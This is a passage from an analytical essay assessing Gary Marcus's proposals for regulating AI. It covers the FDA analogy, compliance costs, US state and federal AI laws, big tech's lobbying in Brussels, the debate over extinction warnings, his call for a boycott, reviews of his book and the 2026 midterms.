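The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a trial can measure whether patients with those conditions get better. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test, and Hirono observed at the hearing that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Some of a chatbot's users will also look for ways to hurt other people with it, unlike patients in a drug trial.

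A drug stays the same after approval, but developers keep updating their models and connecting them to new tools. Recalls are also harder, because no agency can take back every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. Marcus criticises Meta for deciding on its own to release Llama 2 for anyone to download.

Marcus argues that language models fail unpredictably on unfamiliar problems. If he is right, a reviewer can't infer from good test results that a model will be safe in a new situation. That weakens the case for relying on review before release, though it strengthens his case for monitoring afterwards.

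The analogy works better for particular uses. A regulator could run a meaningful trial of a chatbot sold as a therapist, and Marcus did ask for "really tight regulation" of medical and psychiatric advice. But such a rule is close to the "precision regulation" that IBM wanted. For general-purpose models, the analogy still supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to give outsiders evidence of safety before selling to the public, even if that evidence could never be as good as a drug trial's.

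### Would rules stifle innovation?

Marcus told The Deep View that the supposed conflict between regulation and innovation is a "lie". He pointed to seat belts, aviation and medicines, and said drug companies don't give up just because the FDA exists.

These examples show that an industry can survive strict rules, but not that the rules do no harm, because nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed or the patients who had to wait. Marcus's better argument is that rules can direct innovation towards safety and make people more willing to use the product. He told Hendrix that few people would fly if aeroplanes crashed every day. The Deep View also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who expects regulation to create a market for services such as AI auditing.

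Compliance costs are a more serious problem for Marcus, because large companies can absorb them and small ones often can't. He raised this himself in 2023, when he warned Senator Peter Welch about rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". According to Freethink, he sees these costs as something to consider when drafting rules, not a reason to have no rules. His threshold of 100 million users would help, since a company that large can probably afford a review, but requiring companies to pay for all training data would make the problem worse.

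Michael Rosen, a lawyer and fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, would rather let the industry set the standards. In the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, he argues that the AI giants mostly want regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. He prefers guidelines that companies of different sizes adopt through industry associations, which he says can be independent and enforceable. One of his examples is Google's image generator, which drew black American founding fathers because, he says, its programmers had set it up badly. Google apologised and fixed it.

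Rosen has a point about expertise, since the companies employ many of the people who best understand the technology. But the Google case is an easy one, because the mistake embarrassed the company that made it. Marcus is more worried about what economists call negative externalities, which are harms to people other than the maker and the buyer. For example, a voice-cloning tool may satisfy the fraudster who uses it while harming the person he defrauds. And if large companies can capture a government agency, they can probably capture an association that depends on them for members and money. Rosen would need to explain what happens to a company that breaks the guidelines or never joins.

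### What exists now

Around the time the book came out, Marcus complained in *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse* that "not one law has passed" in Washington. By early December 2026 Congress had still not created an AI agency or a federal licence for AI models, though the states have done more.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 during the tour, but the state now has SB 53. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains that since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The revenue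 threshold exempts small companies, which answers part of the objection about compliance costs.

Illinois has gone furthest towards the independent oversight Marcus wanted. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) says it is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The three laws give the public more information and provide for some monitoring after release, but they don't set up the FDA-style approval that Marcus put first on his list for Kennedy. None of these accounts credits Marcus with any of the laws, and in 2023 Altman and Blumenthal were also calling for outside testing or audits.

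Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments come from a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord will partly test whether the industry can police itself, but the first deadline has not yet passed.

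The most ambitious federal proposal now comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In 2024 Marcus told Hendrix that Amodei might be the "worst culprit" among AI executives, because he had warned that AGI might soon kill everyone but had done nothing to slow the race. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading labs. He would also let the government block risky training, and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

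The outside testing resembles Marcus's review, but the power to block training goes further than his proposal at the hearing, which was to restrict mass deployment and let research continue. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Marcus had warned Welch of the same danger. Because the plan targets the leading labs, it would probably put little burden on most small companies, but it would start to apply to a new competitor just as that company caught up with Anthropic.

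## Why did he call for public pressure, and whom did he persuade?

Marcus wants the public to press for his rules because he thinks technology companies have become very good at persuading governments and voters to leave them alone. This lets them avoid paying for the negative externalities of their products, he says. In the chapter excerpted in *Fortune*, he cites machine-written misinformation that damages democracy and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices. He says the companies want citizens to absorb such costs "without them paying a nickel".

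### How companies persuade

The oldest method Marcus describes is overpromising. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1967 that researchers would largely solve artificial intelligence within a generation, and in 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised driverless cars for everyone in five years. Neither man suffered much for being wrong, and big promises bring in money. They also make politicians nervous about interfering with a future source of wealth. Lobbyists in Washington also say that China will get to GPT-5 first, assuming that GPT-5 will change the world.

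Marcus also objects to misleading demonstrations. In 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot solving a Rubik's Cube with one hand. Others had worked out how to solve the puzzle by computer years earlier, and the robot used a special cube with Bluetooth sensors inside. In December 2023 Google showed its Gemini model apparently commenting live on a person's drawings. Google later conceded that it had dubbed the video from still shots, but its share price had already risen briefly by 5%.

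Other methods involve playing down harm and attacking critics. Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, said in May 2023 that governments should hold off on regulating AI until it had done real damage, and he suggested a minimum of a thousand dollars' worth. Marcus compares such arguments to the cigarette industry's. In a manifesto with a long list of enemies, the investor Marc Andreessen complained of "Communists and Luddites". When a senator asked Altman about his finances at the 2023 hearing, Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI, but he didn't mention that he owned part of Y Combinator, an investment firm that held some.

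The two videos are Marcus's best evidence, because anyone can compare what the companies showed with what they had built. His claims about people's motives are weaker. He complains about personal attacks, but he likens Andreessen to Senator Joe McCarthy and says that people who want AI developed as fast as possible seem mainly to want to enrich investors. He also accuses "big tech" of both exaggerating and minimising AI's dangers. Both happened, but Meta's Yann LeCun was dismissing dangers that executives at other companies were emphasising, so it's hard to see a common strategy.

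### The lobbying figures

Marcus's main evidence about lobbying comes from the European Union, which was then negotiating its AI Act. According to Freethink, he cites a lobbying budget of €133 million, up 16%, and 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these meetings, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

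The meeting figures match the original report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), but the budget figure doesn't. The campaign group gives €113 million, up from €97 million in 2021. A rise from €97 million to €133 million would be 37%, so €133 million must be a slip.

The total also covers much more than AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), it is the combined declared spending of 651 companies and associations that lobby on any of the EU's digital policies. The total is probably too low, because spending is declared in ranges and the researchers generally used the bottom of each range. But it doesn't show how much was spent on the AI Act. Sue Halpern missed this in *The Coming Tech Autocracy* (2024), an essay for The New York Review of Books, where she wrote that lobbyists had spent more than €100 million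 in a year trying to make the AI rules voluntary.

The meetings are better evidence because they were specifically about AI. Google alone had ten with commissioners and their staff, almost as many as all civil society groups together. Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with industry.

Corporate Europe Observatory also obtained documents showing what the companies wanted. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. Microsoft and Google wanted to drop a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of the law's articles. The Parliament had already retreated from treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk, which the group attributes to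 the lobbying.

The companies had arguments as well as access. Microsoft said the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", since the same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants. Google said that extra rules for advanced models would be like regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. It called the disclosure duty "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Microsoft's argument is reasonable, though a small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't do much about faults inside the model.

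Some of the resistance came from Europe. France wanted a European rival to ChatGPT and had hopes for the start-up Mistral AI. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised Mistral, called the proposed rules "counterproductive", and 150 European companies signed a letter about the cost of complying. France had its own reasons to resist, although Corporate Europe Observatory treats the European resistance as support for big tech.

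The industry has since spent more on lobbying. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* puts the 2025 total at €151 million. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. Campaigners quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* say the Commission now appears to be giving in, because its plan to loosen digital rules resembles what the companies asked for. The resemblance suggests that lobbying may have shaped the plan, but the Commission also has its own worries about European competitiveness.

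Halpern cites a Politico report that a group backed by Silicon Valley billionaires was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in US congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. She calls this an attempt at regulatory capture, which Marcus had warned the Senate about.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In May 2023, dozens of technology leaders signed a letter warning that AI might cause human extinction. Marcus writes that none of them appears to have slowed down. He thinks such warnings raise share prices by making the products sound more powerful than they are, and distract from problems the companies can't fix. He told Hendrix that an employer's chatbot may be turning down women and minorities now, while a future catastrophe "can't be measured".

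This is why he called Amodei, who had given such warnings himself, perhaps the "worst culprit", though he admitted he didn't know what Amodei really believed. Corporate Europe Observatory made a similar charge in 2023, saying that existential risk got companies meetings with politicians and let them look virtuous by making voluntary promises about the distant future.

The executives could have meant their warnings even though they carried on, since someone who believed them might still think that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful competitors. Amodei's 2026 plan for legislation, which would delay his own company's work, is some evidence that he meant what he said, though it came more than two years after Marcus's remark. It's also unclear how much the warnings distracted anyone. European legislators were working on rules for AI in hiring, education and policing while the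 extinction letter was in the news.

Marcus doesn't reject the long-term risks. In his introduction, he mentions accidental war and "fleets of robots run amok" as worst cases. His complaint is about priorities, and it would be more convincing if he didn't claim to know why other people talk about extinction.

He also guessed, speaking to Hendrix, that OpenAI would earn less from business customers than it hoped and would become "a massive surveillance company", perhaps selling people's data to governments. He pointed out that the company had appointed Paul Nakasone, formerly of the US National Security Agency, to its board, and that Altman had invested in a webcam company and wanted access to users' personal files. In the book, Marcus suggests that by 2034 big tech could act as Orwell's Big Brother.

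None of these facts shows that OpenAI sells data or plans to. OpenAI might have wanted Nakasone for his knowledge of security, since it holds millions of private conversations. It could also use those conversations to watch its users, so the worry is reasonable, but Marcus offered no evidence of the business he predicted.

### The boycott

Marcus thinks governments that depend on campaign contributions won't stand up to these companies, so he wants citizens to do it. He told The Deep View that people should "get loud", talk to their representatives in Congress, write opinion pieces and consider boycotts. He told Hendrix that voters needed to take technology policy as seriously as immigration or the economy. In the epilogue he proposes, as a simple first step, a boycott of generative AI companies that use artists' work without consent or pay.

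Hendrix asked whether there was an ethical company to switch to. Marcus said none of the big ones qualified. He said people could wait or use image generators from some small companies, though these weren't very good. He said he didn't use generative AI himself and hadn't used it to write the book. He thought the effect would be "amazing" if everyone stopped using it for six months, because the companies' valuations depended so heavily on expected revenue.

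Hendrix then compared generative AI to original sin. He said many people seem to accept that the companies took the world's writing and art without asking, but keep using the products because they find them valuable. He asked whether Marcus was saying they should stop. Marcus said society would be better off in the long run if they did, since companies have little reason to build something better while customers put up with the current products. He compared stopping to waiting for a car with seat belts and airbags, but recognised that the comparison was limited because much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the user. He said using it was morally problematic, like buying goods made by underpaid workers.

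That is a good reason for a conscientious person to stop, but it also explains why most people won't. Suppose each user gains $20 a month from a chatbot and causes $30 of harm, spread evenly over a million users. If they all use it, each is $10 worse off than if nobody did. But a user who gives it up alone loses $20 and spares himself only a tiny fraction of a cent in harm. Economists usually recommend taxes or rules for this kind of problem, because these change everyone's behaviour at once. Marcus wants rules too, and he told Hendrix that he didn't expect enough people to join a boycott.

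He was right about that. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it every day. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026). If there was a boycott, these products still grew very quickly.

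Writers got further by going to court. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, The Rio Times reports. The claims were about how Anthropic had obtained the books, so the settlement doesn't establish a general right to payment when AI is trained on writers' work.

### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers agreed with Marcus about the problem, but some doubted his solutions. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star and found him convincing on the need for public pressure. The reviewer thought some of his proposals "more hopeful than realistic" but called the boycott "a good place to begin", though it has so far proved to be one of the less realistic proposals.

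Publishers Weekly called the book "shrewd and levelheaded". The reviewer described paying artists and protecting privacy as "the usual calls". The reviewer preferred Marcus's suggestion that the government consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in case AI destroys many jobs. That idea isn't among the book's eleven policy headings.

Penguin Random House lists the book as one of the New Yorker's best of 2024 and quotes several other reviews. ZDNET's reviewer thought it should be "required reading" for practically everyone. The Los Angeles Review of Books recommended it to people "unfamiliar with the main concerns about generative AI", which suggests that experts wouldn't learn much from it. Politico called it a "sweeping polemic", which could be praise or criticism.

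The page also quotes one word, "Mighty", from Halpern's essay in the New York Review of Books, which covered three other books as well. Her full phrase was "short but mighty broadside". She shared Marcus's view of the companies and called his AI agency "a fine idea", but she said a Republican president would surely never create one. She thought a Democratic president would struggle too, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court had ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts generally deferred to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The proposal she found most intriguing came from the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who wants AI engineers to be licensed, as doctors are.

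Michael Rosen of the Washington Free Beacon was the least sympathetic reviewer. He called Marcus's claims "one-sided and unsupported" and said most of the dangers came from AI's programmers, who can correct their mistakes. He also saw little evidence that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) do more damage than the media distortions people have always produced.

Rosen is partly right. Marcus writes that fair elections "may become a thing of the past", and his evidence includes a fake recording that may have changed the result of Slovakia's 2023 election and fake calls in Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. These incidents are worrying, but they don't come close to showing that fair elections might end. But Marcus also says in the same introduction that nobody knows whether AI will help or harm humanity on balance, that its potential benefits are enormous and that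 the most likely outcome is a mixture. The chapter on persuasion is much more one-sided.

The AI giants' lobbying in Brussels doesn't fit well with Rosen's claim that they want regulation to keep out smaller competitors. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says the companies called for regulation in public but fiercely resisted rules for foundation models in private. By October 2023 Microsoft was asking the EU to regulate only the most capable models. About ten companies, including Microsoft, made such models, so the proposal would have spared most of Microsoft's smaller competitors. Altman's licensing proposal in Washington probably supports Rosen's claim better.

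### Apathy and the 2026 midterms

In his commentary for the Arts Fuse, Jewell argued that Marcus was out of touch with the people he hoped to rouse. He said they were used to piracy and had long since traded their privacy for convenience. He thought they were unlikely to side with billionaires on copyright, and that the resulting rules would only serve the powerful. He also asked how often anyone had mentioned the dangers of AI in the 2024 presidential campaign.

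Jewell's point about who benefits applies best to copyright, where a large publisher can negotiate a better deal than a freelance illustrator. But Marcus also wants ordinary people to share the profits from their data and companies to be liable for the harm they cause, and Jewell doesn't explain how those rules would help billionaires.

Jewell had a stronger case about apathy. Most of the public already agreed with Marcus before the book came out, but in 2024 people mostly voted on other issues. Halpern cites an Ipsos survey from November 2023 in which more than 70% of Americans wanted standards for testing AI's safety. In an earlier survey, 83% didn't trust the companies to develop it responsibly.

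By the 2026 midterm elections, AI had become a campaign issue. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026) reports that candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills, which they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and the law firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) adds that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups favouring stronger safety rules did well.

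This is the best evidence so far for Marcus's theory that public pressure can work. But Transformer also judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and neither analysis credits Marcus or his book. The candidates also talked about slightly different issues, namely voters' own jobs, children and electricity bills. Marcus had written about jobs, but in his talk with Hendrix he mostly asked people to act on behalf of artists, defamed strangers and neighbours who might be cheated. Transformer thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.
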